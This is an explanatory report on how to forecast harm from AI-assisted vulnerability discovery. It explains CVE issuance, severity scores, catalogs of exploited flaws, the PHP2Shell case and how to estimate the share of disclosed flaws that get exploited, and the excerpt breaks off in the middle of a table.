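# From vulnerabilities found to vulnerabilities exploited: forecasting real-world harm from AI vulnerability discovery

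## The steps between a software flaw and an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security, for instance to read or alter private data or take a system offline. Researchers, software companies and criminals have looked for such flaws for decades. AI models now do much of the searching, and the number of published vulnerabilities has jumped. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to searching with AI.

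Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, about 1.4% by VulnCheck's figure, so twice as many published flaws may not mean twice as many attacks. Forecasting the harm from AI vulnerability discovery requires following flaws from their discovery by a person or a model until a victim loses money, data or a working service, and estimating how many get that far.

### An example: PHP2Shell

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers behind a large part of the web. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the flaws had been in the code for years and could let an attacker with no account on a server take control of it.

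An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have. With PHP2Shell, the attacker gains control of the server. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger the flaw. It may only crash a test copy of the software, which falls far short of an attack that works reliably on other people's machines.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, and people also use the term for the vulnerability itself. PHP2Shell has two, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit them before the patches came out. Exploitation "in the wild" means use against real systems without permission, rather than in a test.

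A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and an n-day is one they exploit after its disclosure or repair. PHP2Shell was a zero-day and then an n-day. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported that the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches.

Some analysts define these terms differently. Greig (2026), in *Google*, described zero-days as flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them, and n-days as flaws that are already patched and public. Under these definitions, PHP2Shell was neither a zero-day nor an n-day between October 17 and 20, because the maintainers knew of the flaw but had not released a fix. Counts of zero-days that use different definitions may therefore not be comparable. For forecasting, it is more useful to classify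 flaws by whether a fix is available, because that determines whether a potential victim can do much about the flaw.

### The chain of stages

The usual path from a flaw to a loss has nine stages, and a flaw can drop out at any of them.

| Stage | Who acts | How a flaw drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate found | A researcher, a company's security staff, or an AI tool that they run | Nobody has time to look at the tool's output |
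| 2. Confirmed real | The finder, or the maintainer who gets the report | The bug has no effect on security, or someone has found it already |
| 3. Reported | The finder | The finder cannot reach the supplier, or prefers to keep quiet |
| 4. Fixed | The supplier or maintainers | They lack time, dispute the report, or no longer support the product |
| 5. Published as a CVE | An organization with authority to issue the identifier | The supplier repairs the flaw without announcing it |
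| 6. Working exploit built | Researchers, exploit sellers or attackers | Other defenses get in the way, or the effort is not worth it |
| 7. Used in the wild | Attackers | They have easier ways in |
| 8. Many systems compromised | Attackers, and the operators who do or do not patch | Few systems run the product, or operators patch quickly |
| 9. Losses suffered | Victims | Defenders remove the intruders before they do damage |

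The stages usually happen in this order, but they don't have to. A finder often builds a working exploit at stage 2 to prove that the flaw is real. Popular AI reports that in the PHP2Shell case, AI helped researchers do this and then helped defenders test the repairs. A CVE can also come out before a fix exists.

A flaw that stalls at stage 3 or 4 can still do harm, because it remains in the software and somebody else may find it. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug long before it became public. A fix at stage 4 protects no one until operators install it, and Arghire noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

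The gaps between the later stages are just as wide. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that the flaws were present in 70% of websites, which gives a rough size for the pool of possible victims. The first attempts that security companies saw hit their own monitoring sensors, so those attempts compromised nobody. A week after the patches, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls after China-linked hackers went after targets in four countries. That figure counts the systems compromised in one set of attacks and doesn't measure what the victims lost.

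A flaw can also cause losses without being exploited. On October 21, website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organizations, took their own services offline while they prepared to patch. Popular AI pointed out that this downtime does not establish that anyone had hacked the sites. It was still a loss, and a forecast that counts only compromised systems would miss it.

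### Two routes to exploitation

In the table, defenders or researchers find the flaw first, but an attacker can also find one, build an exploit and use it while no defender knows about the flaw. Stages 6 and 7 then come straight after the discovery, and the report, repair and CVE follow only if somebody notices the attack. Typically, an investigator finds traces on a compromised system, works out how the intruder got in, and tells the supplier.

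Public records of the second route therefore include only the cases that somebody caught. If an intelligence service has used a flaw for three years and nobody has noticed, the flaw is missing from every catalog and yearly total. Similarly, the recorded start of an attack is the day somebody first noticed it. Security companies first saw attempts to use PHP2Shell on October 17, but attackers may have started earlier.

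PHP2Shell shows how close the two routes can be. According to OpenAI, as Constantin reported, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. Attackers were still trying to exploit them before the patch was out. The dates alone don't show whether those attackers found the flaws independently or learned of them from the people preparing the patch. Either way, finding a flaw first helps defenders much less if the patch isn't out before attackers try to exploit it.

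Once a fix is public, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version of the software with the new one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributed the year's rise in exploitation to fast, targeted use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days," as Greig reported. It also raised the possibility that attackers now use language models to automate this comparison.

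If they are right, AI can add to the harm without finding any new flaws. Repairs would also have mixed effects. When an AI tool finds a flaw and the maintainers fix it, operators who install the patch are safer, but those who don't may be worse off because the fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. The net effect depends on how quickly people patch and on how many attackers already knew of the flaw, which is usually unknown.

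### What a CVE number counts

Most public totals of vulnerabilities count CVEs, so the rules for issuing them affect almost every figure in the field. The CVE system dates from 1999. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow only authorized organizations to issue the identifiers. These numbering authorities include software and hardware suppliers, open-source projects, researchers, national incident response teams and companies that run bug bounties (payments for reported flaws).

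Each authority has a defined scope, often its own products, and the authority whose scope best fits a flaw decides first whether to assign it a CVE number. The supplier of a faulty product therefore often makes this decision. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if one does, direct another authority to issue the CVE.

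A few of the rules matter a great deal to anyone using the totals:

- Only public flaws count. An authority must not assign a CVE to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or expects to disclose, and if disclosure never comes it must reject the number.
- The unit is the flaw that maintainers can fix independently. One flaw in a shared piece of code gets one CVE, even if a thousand products contain that code. PHP2Shell was one attack to the press and is two CVEs.
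- Software that was never publicly available should not get CVEs. A serious hole in a bank's in-house payment system normally adds nothing to the count.
- Doubtful cases lean toward inclusion. An authority that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should issue the CVE, and it may reject the record later as a duplicate or as no vulnerability at all.

A CVE total is the number of separately fixable, publicly disclosed flaws in publicly available products. It excludes flaws that nobody has found and some that have been found. For example, a company could use an AI model to find and fix thousands of flaws in its own private code without changing the total.

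Authorities reserve CVE numbers ahead of time, and some are never published, so the digits at the end of an identifier are not a running total of published CVEs either. PHP2Shell's numbers were already above 109,000 in October, but VulnCheck's count of published CVEs did not pass 100,000 until November 13.

### What a severity score measures

Many CVEs come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the nonprofit FIRST maintains. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 and above is "critical." A heading in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) reads, in part, "Measures Severity, not Risk." A critical score doesn't predict attacks, though news reports often treat it as if it did.

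The heading refers to the base score, which is the number people usually quote. It combines how hard the flaw is to exploit in principle (whether an attacker can reach it over a network, needs an account, or needs a user to click on something) with how much damage a successful exploit could do to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. It does not include whether anyone wants to attack the product or how many people use it, so a flaw in a program with forty users can score the same as a flaw in PHP.

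CVSS has a separate group of "threat" values that record whether an exploit exists and whether anyone has used it. These are often blank. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the database does not assess them. Version 4.0 treats a blank threat value as the worst case, so the score is as high as if attacks were under way. The score falls if an analyst looks for an exploit or an attack and records finding no sign of either. Missing technical details can also raise a score. If a supplier announces a vulnerability without giving any details, the NVD's policy is to rate it 10.0.

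The source of the scores has also changed. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to analyze every CVE, after submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritizes flaws that meet certain criteria, and no longer routinely adds its own score when the issuing authority has already given one. Trends in the share of flaws rated "critical" that span April 2026 may therefore partly reflect the change in who assigns the scores.

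CVSS is still useful, because a flaw that can do little damage is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, however often attackers exploit it. But Abdullahi (2026) rightly argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams also need data on exploitation, on which of their systems are exposed, and on what those systems do for the business. A forecaster needs much the same data for every organization's systems.

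### Placing an AI result on the chain

Published claims about AI and vulnerabilities refer to different stages of the chain. A claim that a model "found 10,000 flaws" could be about stage 1, 2 or 5, depending on whether its maker counted candidates, confirmed flaws or CVEs. A benchmark score is evidence about finding flaws or building exploits under test conditions. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. That figure belongs to stage 5 and includes only CVEs above a severity threshold, and severity ratings don't measure how likely an attack is.

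For flaws that defenders find first, the arithmetic that joins the early stages to the later ones is simple enough:

exploited flaws = candidates × share confirmed × share of those published × share of those exploited

Each stage's share applies only to flaws that passed the stage before, but stages are easy to skip. VulnCheck's 1.4%, for example, is the share of published CVEs that are exploited. Multiplying it by 10,000 candidates gives 140 exploited flaws, which would be right only if every candidate were real and became a CVE, and if attackers found the AI's discoveries as attractive as the average published flaw. The 1.4% also includes flaws that received a CVE only because someone caught attackers using them.

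Even a good estimate of exploited flaws stops at stage 7. Estimating the harm from AI also requires knowing how many systems run the faulty software, how quickly their operators patch it, roughly what attackers do once inside, and what they would have managed without AI. Interpreting any AI result therefore means identifying which stage it is evidence about, and what else someone would have to know to get from that stage to an attack, and from an attack to a loss.

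## Choosing a count of exploited vulnerabilities

VulnCheck's 1.4% figure depends on a count of the flaws that attackers have used, and several other organizations keep their own counts. The counts for 2026 range from about 13 newly exploited flaws a month to more than 80. One count is 71% above its 2025 average, while another has hardly changed. The organizations accept different evidence, watch different products and compare different months, so a forecaster who doesn't check these differences could be misled about the trend.

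### How exploitation comes to light

The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from incident response, the investigation of systems that hackers have broken into. It establishes that a compromise happened, but only if the victim noticed the intrusion, paid for an investigation and allowed the findings to be shared. Suppliers also announce that attackers have used a flaw in their product, often in the same notice as the patch. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) found little documentation of how suppliers decide that a flaw has been exploited.

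Other evidence comes from machines that record attacks. A honeypot is a decoy computer put on the internet to see what attackers try on it. An intrusion-detection sensor sits on a working network and compares the traffic with patterns of known attacks. Both produce data quickly, but someone must have described the attack first. According to *New Dashboard Attack Statistics Enhancements* (2023), the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, had thousands of sensors around the world. Shadowserver labels an attack with a CVE only once it has a detection rule for that attack, and according to its *Exploited vulnerabilities*, it doesn't go back to label older traffic. A flaw can therefore first appear in its figures long after attackers began using it.

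A known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is a list of CVEs for which the keeper accepts evidence of exploitation in the wild. Keepers rely heavily on other people's observations. The best-known catalog belongs to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which searches public sources and buys threat-intelligence services, as SecurityWeek reported. VulnCheck draws on a wider range of sources. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 79 sources that were the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of the year. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 of those flaws, and CISA for 19.

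GCVE, a group that develops standards for vulnerability data, maintains a running comparison called *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*. In late September 2026, it covered five catalogs and 3,135 flaws. The evidence of exploitation consisted only of reports for 58% of the flaws, only of first-hand observations, such as honeypot data, for 10%, and of both for 32%.

### Attempts and successful attacks

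A flaw can enter a catalog without anyone having broken into a real system. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines "active exploitation" to include attempts that fail because the target isn't vulnerable. The definition also covers attacks that work on a honeypot, which CISA classes as attempts because the attacker gets no real information. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and publishing a proof of concept don't count. PHP2Shell met this standard as soon as the first attempts reached security companies' sensors, before there was any known victim.

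The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products sold in the EU, uses a similar definition. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused the flaw in a system without the owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). Ruohonen found that the act mostly doesn't specify how to establish this, so it's unclear whether a failed attempt would be enough.

GCVE's comparison also recorded the strongest claim about each flaw in any of the five catalogs. For only 333 flaws, or 11%, was that claim a confirmed compromise. For 79% it was "successful exploitation," and for 10% it was an attempt. "Successful exploitation" can include an exploit that worked only on a decoy, which harms nobody. The 333 are therefore a better starting point for estimating damage than the whole list, although many victims never publish how the attackers got in.

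### What each count includes

CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE, if there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and if users have a clear action to take, such as installing an update or removing an unsupported product. The last condition exists because a listing affects what federal agencies are legally required to do, and CISA can't usefully order them to fix a flaw that has no remedy.

That role changed in 2026. CISA created the catalog in 2021 along with a directive that required civilian federal agencies to deal with every flaw on it. Executive Gov reported that a new directive replaced the old one in June. The new directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), makes a listing one of four factors that determine how urgently an agency must patch. The other three are whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the whole exploit, and how much control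 they gain. The directive doesn't apply to national security systems, certain military and intelligence systems, or private companies, though CISA urges companies to use the catalog.

VulnCheck also requires a CVE, but it draws on so many observers that it includes flaws in products few federal agencies run. In the first half of 2026, a third of its additions were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. WordPress plugins made up much of that third.

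"The European catalog" can mean either of two lists. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Union Vulnerability Database, in which Ruohonen found 1,510 entries marked as exploited. Most of these were synchronized from other databases, and the total is close to that of CISA's catalog at the end of 2025 (about 1,480), so it would be a mistake to treat it as an independent count. ENISA also keeps a much smaller list of flaws reported by Europe's national incident response teams. It had 56 entries in late September 2026 and 92 on November 30, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*. CISA's catalog included 72 of those 92.

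The smaller list may soon grow for reasons unrelated to attackers. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in a product they sell in the EU. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) described a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These notices go to ENISA and national response teams, and some may never become public. But if they reveal exploitation that manufacturers used to keep to themselves, European figures will rise even without more attacks.

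Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) publishes monthly counts of exploited vulnerabilities from its own research. It works alongside Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins at large organizations. GTIG's counts are small and consist mostly of zero-days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, 11 of them zero-days. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, only 23% of flaws showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. The two definitions don't match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

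Shadowserver's figures differ from all of these because they measure attack traffic. Shadowserver describes what it detects as attempts and ranks flaws by the number of internet addresses attacking them. Many of these flaws are old. In the first week of September 2026, its honeypots recorded attacks on flaws with CVE numbers from 2017 and 2018. The figures are useful for deciding what to protect, but a recorded attack doesn't mean that attackers have started using a new flaw.

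| Count | What gets a flaw in | Scope | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | CVE, evidence of an attack or attempt, and a clear remedy | Any product; ten suppliers account for 39% of 2026 additions | Within 24 hours of receiving evidence | 1,807 on November 30, 2026 |
| VulnCheck | CVE and a report of exploitation from any of dozens of sources | Any product, with many website plugins | Depends on the first public report | 495 added in the first half of 2026 |
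| ENISA's own list | Report from a national response team | Any product | Depends on the reporting team | 92 on November 30, 2026 |
| GTIG | GTIG's own research | Mostly zero-days | Periodic reports | 18 a month in 2026 |
| Shadowserver | Attack on a honeypot that matches a detection rule | Web-based attacks on servers | Daily, once a rule exists | 1,307 in late September 2026 |

The 24-hour figure for CISA comes from SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations* and is measured from when evidence of exploitation reaches the agency. That evidence may arrive long after the CVE is published. GCVE calculated a median of 246 days between a CVE's publication and its appearance in CISA's catalog, but this includes old flaws that CISA added when it opened the catalog, so it overstates the delay for new ones. 0dayNews, using its own records, calculated a median of zero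 days for the same catalog. Forecasters would need to check the underlying dates before using either median.

### How far the counts disagree about 2026

| Count | Period | Newly exploited flaws | Per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | April to June | 40 | 13 | Roughly steady |
| GTIG | January to August | About 144 | 18 | Up 71% on the 2025 average of 10.5 |
| CISA | January 1 to November 27 | 324 | 30 | Up 45% on the same dates in 2025 |
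| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 83 | Up 10% on the previous six months |

The top row comes from the security company Rapid7, whose *AI threats are here* (2026) reported that newly exploited flaws held steady in the second quarter while disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws doubled from a year earlier.

The CISA figures come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), which reports 324 additions to the catalog from January 1 to November 27, 2026, against 224 in the same period of 2025. Comparing 324 with the 245 additions in all of 2025 would understate the rise, at 32%. Two other checks support the count. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* matches it for every month of 2026 up to October and shows 39 for November instead of 42. The catalog also grew by 81 between September 26 and November 30, close to the 78 additions that KBY Technologies counted in October and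 November.

Different periods explain some of the disagreement. KBY Technologies' monthly figures make it possible to recalculate CISA's growth for the months that the other organizations used:

- Over GTIG's period, January to August, CISA added 25 flaws a month, 24% more than its 2025 average. GTIG's own count rose 71%.
- Over VulnCheck's period, CISA added 146 flaws, 29% more than in the previous six months. VulnCheck's count rose 10%.
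- Over Rapid7's period, CISA added 75 flaws, 27% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Rapid7 saw little change.

The measured growth also depends on the baseline. CISA's 146 additions in the first half of 2026 were 29% above the previous half-year but only 11% above the first half of 2025, because additions fell in the second half of 2025.

Most of CISA's 45% increase came after July. Up to the end of July it had added 172 flaws, compared with 152 a year earlier. From August to November 27 it added 152, compared with 72. The other counts in the table end in June or August, so they can't be used to check most of this jump. Attackers may well have become busier, and PHP2Shell falls in this period. But CISA had also changed its directive in June, and its own practice may have changed too. KBY Technologies suggested that a sharp slowdown in additions without fewer attacks would point to a change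 in how CISA works, and the same reasoning applies to a sharp rise without more attacks.

Scope explains much of the remaining difference between the counts. About 165 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, or a third, are in content management systems, which is more than CISA's total for all products in the same six months. Microsoft has the most entries among CISA's 2026 additions, with 41, and Cisco's rose from 7 to 22. On Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges four catalogs including CISA's and VulnCheck's, listings for web publishing software and plugins rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, while listings for operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3.

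Some of that growth may come from wider issuing of CVEs rather than more exploitation. Garrity noted that the increase in exploited CVEs from 2024 coincided with a decision by Patchstack and two other WordPress security companies to issue far more CVEs for plugins. A flaw without a CVE can't enter the catalog, so issuing more of them can raise the count even if attackers don't change their behavior. Zero Day Clock argues instead that wider issuing of CVEs inflated the number of published flaws but not the number of catalog listings. For plugins, Garrity's explanation is more convincing.

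GTIG's count rose for different reasons. Subtracting zero-days from its totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so n-days supplied roughly 4.5 of the 7.5 extra flaws a month. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, but the 2026 average includes 22 in August. Without August, it would be about 9.4, not far above the 2025 level. One unusual month can change such a small count a lot, particularly as attackers often use several zero-days in a single operation.

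The two broad catalogs suggest that known exploitation rose moderately in the first half of 2026, by between 10% and 30% depending on the catalog and the baseline. GTIG's narrower count suggests a steeper rise among the attacks it tracks. The evidence that exploitation has doubled since August comes mainly from CISA and needs confirmation from VulnCheck's figures for the second half of the year.

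### What the catalogs miss

VulnCheck runs its own decoys, which it calls canaries. They are real computers running vulnerable software, so a working exploit takes control of them. In the first half of 2026, the canaries recorded exploitation of 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA's catalog listed only 12 of those 61.

Under its written rule, CISA accepts attacks on honeypots as evidence, so reliance on honeypots doesn't explain why the other 49 were missing from its catalog. Some of the missing flaws were also exploited successfully. Attackers used two in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into the canaries, steal login credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The evidence may not have reached CISA, or CISA may have seen no clear remedy to recommend. Either way, a flaw's absence from the catalog is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

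The 61 are only the flaws that attackers tried on the products VulnCheck chose to expose to the internet, so we can't conclude from them that CISA catches one exploited flaw in five. Honeypots also miss many exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock reported that Shadowserver's honeypots have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws in the KEV catalog. The share was 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products. A honeypot that waits for web traffic won't record an attack that begins when someone opens a malicious document or receives a message on a phone.

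Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and checking how many animals turn up in both. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much exploitation the catalogs miss. CISA added 146 flaws in the half-year, VulnCheck's canaries recorded 61, and 12 appeared in both:

146 × 61 ÷ 12 ≈ 740 exploited flaws

That is about 50% more than VulnCheck's 495, but it's only an illustration. Some of the 12 may have entered CISA's catalog at other times, and the method assumes that every flaw is equally likely to appear in a sample. CISA lists many flaws in products that decoys rarely imitate, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. A flaw that a spy agency uses against a few chosen people has almost no chance of appearing in either sample, which lowers the estimate.

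Merging catalogs can't fix that last problem, because no catalog can include an attack that nobody noticed. Zero Day Clock's four catalogs together listed 674 flaws in eight months, or 84 a month, barely more than VulnCheck alone.

This matters for forecasts about AI because AI could change how much exploitation people notice. The catalogs could stay flat while the harm grows if AI helps attackers avoid detection, or grow faster than the attacks do if it helps defenders recognize attacks in their records.

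### Matching the count to the question

CISA's catalog is the best choice for a forecast that someone will score later. It is public, its rules are in writing, and every entry has a date. A question such as "how many flaws will CISA add in the first half of 2027?" has a clear answer, as long as everyone understands that it is about CISA's listings. For the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use, VulnCheck's wider catalog is a better numerator. GTIG's zero-day figures, preferably averaged over six months or more, suit questions about whether skilled attackers are obtaining unknown flaws faster. Shadowserver suits a company that wants to know what attackers are trying on its web servers this week. None of these counts gives the number of victims, which has to come from incident and loss data.

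Several signs suggest that a writer has misused a count:

- The comparison mixes organizations. Going from GTIG's 10.5 a month in 2025 to CISA's 30 in 2026 would look like a near-tripling of exploitation, and it would mean nothing.
- The writer treats the date of a listing as the date when attacks began. CISA's additions in 2026 include flaws from as far back as 2008.
- Agreement between catalogs appears as independent confirmation. GCVE found that 49% of shared flaws entered their catalogs on the same day, often because one catalog had copied another's date.
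- The writer calls the entries "attacks" or "breaches." One entry can stand for a single attempt on a decoy or for thousands of hacked companies.
- The count depends on labels that keepers add later. KBY Technologies found that 28 of CISA's 2026 additions carried a mark for use in ransomware, against 29 a year earlier, and concluded that ransomware use hadn't risen. But CISA sometimes adds the mark long after the listing. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* shows it doing so in November 2026 for a flaw with a 2024 CVE number, so the 2026 figure may still rise.
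- The writer gives no date for the count. Keepers edit and remove entries, and the same log recorded two removals across three catalogs in about a month.

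## Working out what share of disclosed flaws is exploited

Estimates of the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use range from well under 1% to about 6%. For a batch of 10,000 flaws, that means anywhere from a few dozen to about 600 exploited flaws. Most of the estimates are reasonable for what they measure, but they differ in which exploited flaws they count, what total they divide by and how much time they allow for attacks to appear.

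### Two ways to compute it

The formula is short:

exploited share = exploited CVEs ÷ published CVEs

The quick method, a period ratio, divides the number of flaws a catalog added during a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. CVE.ICU lists 48,150 CVEs for that year, so the ratio is 1.8%.

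The slower method takes all the CVEs published in a given period and counts how many of them attackers go on to use. VulnCheck reported that 47.7% of the 884 flaws had 2025 CVE numbers, which is about 422 flaws. That is 0.9% of the 48,150 CVEs published in 2025, consistent with the "less than 1%" that CIO Dive took from VulnCheck's annual report. The 0.9% is slightly rough because the year in a CVE number isn't always the year of publication.

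One company's data for one year can therefore support both 1.8% and 0.9%. The period ratio compares attackers' activity with the number of new flaws, but more than half of the exploited flaws it counts came from earlier years. The group method suits a claim that an AI model found 10,000 flaws better, because we want to predict how many of those particular flaws will be exploited. Its weakness is that 0.9% can't be the final figure for 2025, because flaws published in December had been public for less than a month when the year ended.

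### Follow-up time

Follow-up time is how long a group of flaws has been observed since publication. It is close to zero for flaws counted when Microsoft publishes its monthly releases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported such counts by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit. Microsoft's September 2026 release had 975 advisories, and attackers had already exploited three of the flaws (0.3%). October's had 1,415, and attackers had already exploited one (0.07%). These shares leave out any exploitation after the release.

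Much of the exploitation comes more than a month after publication. Of the 884 exploited flaws in Garrity's 2025 data, 38% had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication and another 26% within the first year. The remaining 36% had been public for more than a year, including 111 flaws that were over four years old. CISA's catalog shows a similar pattern. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) found that a third of the exploited flaws in its 2026 figures had CVEs from 2025 or earlier.

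A fair comparison gives each group's flaws the same amount of time to be exploited. One of Zero Day Clock's charts does this by counting only attacks within 90 days of publication. In September, the chart marked the 2026 group as 44% observable, presumably because most of that year's flaws hadn't been public for 90 days.

Follow-up time also depends on accurate publication dates. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE system, has acknowledged wrong publication timestamps in 87% of its own recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An error of a few days could move a flaw into or out of a 31-day window, though it hardly matters over four years. ZeroDayClock, apparently an earlier version of the same scoreboard, grouped flaws by the year in the CVE number because the US vulnerability database sometimes gives old CVEs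 new publication dates. This avoids the redating problem but introduces a smaller error, because organizations reserve CVE numbers in advance and may publish the flaw in a later year.

Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, lets analysts include recent groups of flaws without treating their history as complete. For each age, the analyst calculates a rate by dividing the number of flaws that attackers first used at that age by the number that reached it unexploited and under observation. A flaw published three weeks ago counts toward the rates for its first three weeks and is left out of the rates for later ages.

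If h₁, h₂ and so on are the chances of exploitation in successive age bands, then:

share exploited by the end of the last band = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

With chances as small as these, simply adding them gives almost the same answer.

Combining Garrity's ages for the 495 flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026 with the monthly CVE totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) can give a rough estimate of the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited.

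| Age at first exploitation | Exploited flaws | Flaws in that age band | Chance of exploitation while in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 days | 189 | 34,903 published in the half-year | 0.54% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | About 46,800 on average | 0.61% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | About 41,400 on average | 0.27% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | About 57,100 on average | 0.26% |

The last three rows need scaling up because a flaw stays in each of those age bands for longer than the six months the data covers. For flaws one to two years old, 56 out of 41,400 is 0.14% in half a year, or 0.27% over the full year that a flaw spends in that band.

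The four chances add up to about 1.7% within four years, higher than the period ratio of 1.4% for the same half-year. The period ratio is lower because it compares old exploited flaws, which come from years with fewer CVEs, with the much larger number of flaws published in 2026. When publication is growing quickly, a period ratio tends to understate the share of new flaws that will eventually be exploited.

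But the 1.7% will be right only if attackers use flaws disclosed in 2026 as often in their second, third and fourth years as they now use flaws of those ages. If AI is mostly adding flaws that attackers don't want, the 1.7% is too high.

### From 2.7% to 1.4%

Garrity calculated VulnCheck's period ratio for each half-year. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. We can estimate the numbers behind it from Epoch AI's totals.

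| Half-year | CVEs published | Newly exploited flaws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 14,663 | About 400 | 2.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 23,590 | About 434 | 1.8% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24,211 | About 450 | 1.9% |
| First half of 2026 | 34,903 | 495 | 1.4% |

Only the 495 is a published count. The 400 is the ratio multiplied by the number of CVEs. The 450 comes from Garrity's statement that exploited flaws grew 10% in the following half-year, and the 434 is the 2025 total of 884 minus that 450.

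The ratio almost halved because published CVEs rose by 138%, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by about a quarter. Measuring from the peak also makes the fall look as large as possible, and the ratio hardly moved during 2025.

The last step down shows the arithmetic most clearly. By Garrity's figures, CVEs grew 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and exploited flaws grew 10%:

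1.86% × 1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.4%

If the number of published flaws had stayed at 24,211, the same 495 exploited flaws would have raised the share to 2.0%. Attackers were using more flaws than before, so someone who heard only that the share fell by a quarter might wrongly conclude that the internet had become safer.

CISA's catalog shows the same pattern. Rosendahl found that through September 2026, published CVEs were up 105% on a year earlier but additions to the catalog were up only 37%, so the ratio of additions to published CVEs fell by about a third. Additions had already grown 30% from 2024 to 2025, before most of the surge in CVEs.

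Google's much smaller count is an exception. Greig reported that Google's researchers had counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Each count is about 0.25% of the CVEs published in the same period, so exploitation of the flaws Google tracks kept pace with disclosure.

### Exploitation within 31 days

A ratio could fall partly because some attacks haven't happened yet, so Garrity also looked at early exploitation. Roughly 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. Garrity called this steady, comparing it with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

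The periods need care. If 196 and 194 were full-year totals, reaching 200 in six months would mean that early exploitation had doubled. But Garrity's breakdown by age shows 334 flaws exploited within 31 days in 2025 as a whole, so the 194 must cover only half of that year. The natural reading is that all three figures are for first halves:

| CVEs published in | Exploited within 31 days | CVEs published | Share |
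|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 196 | 20,309 | 0.97% |
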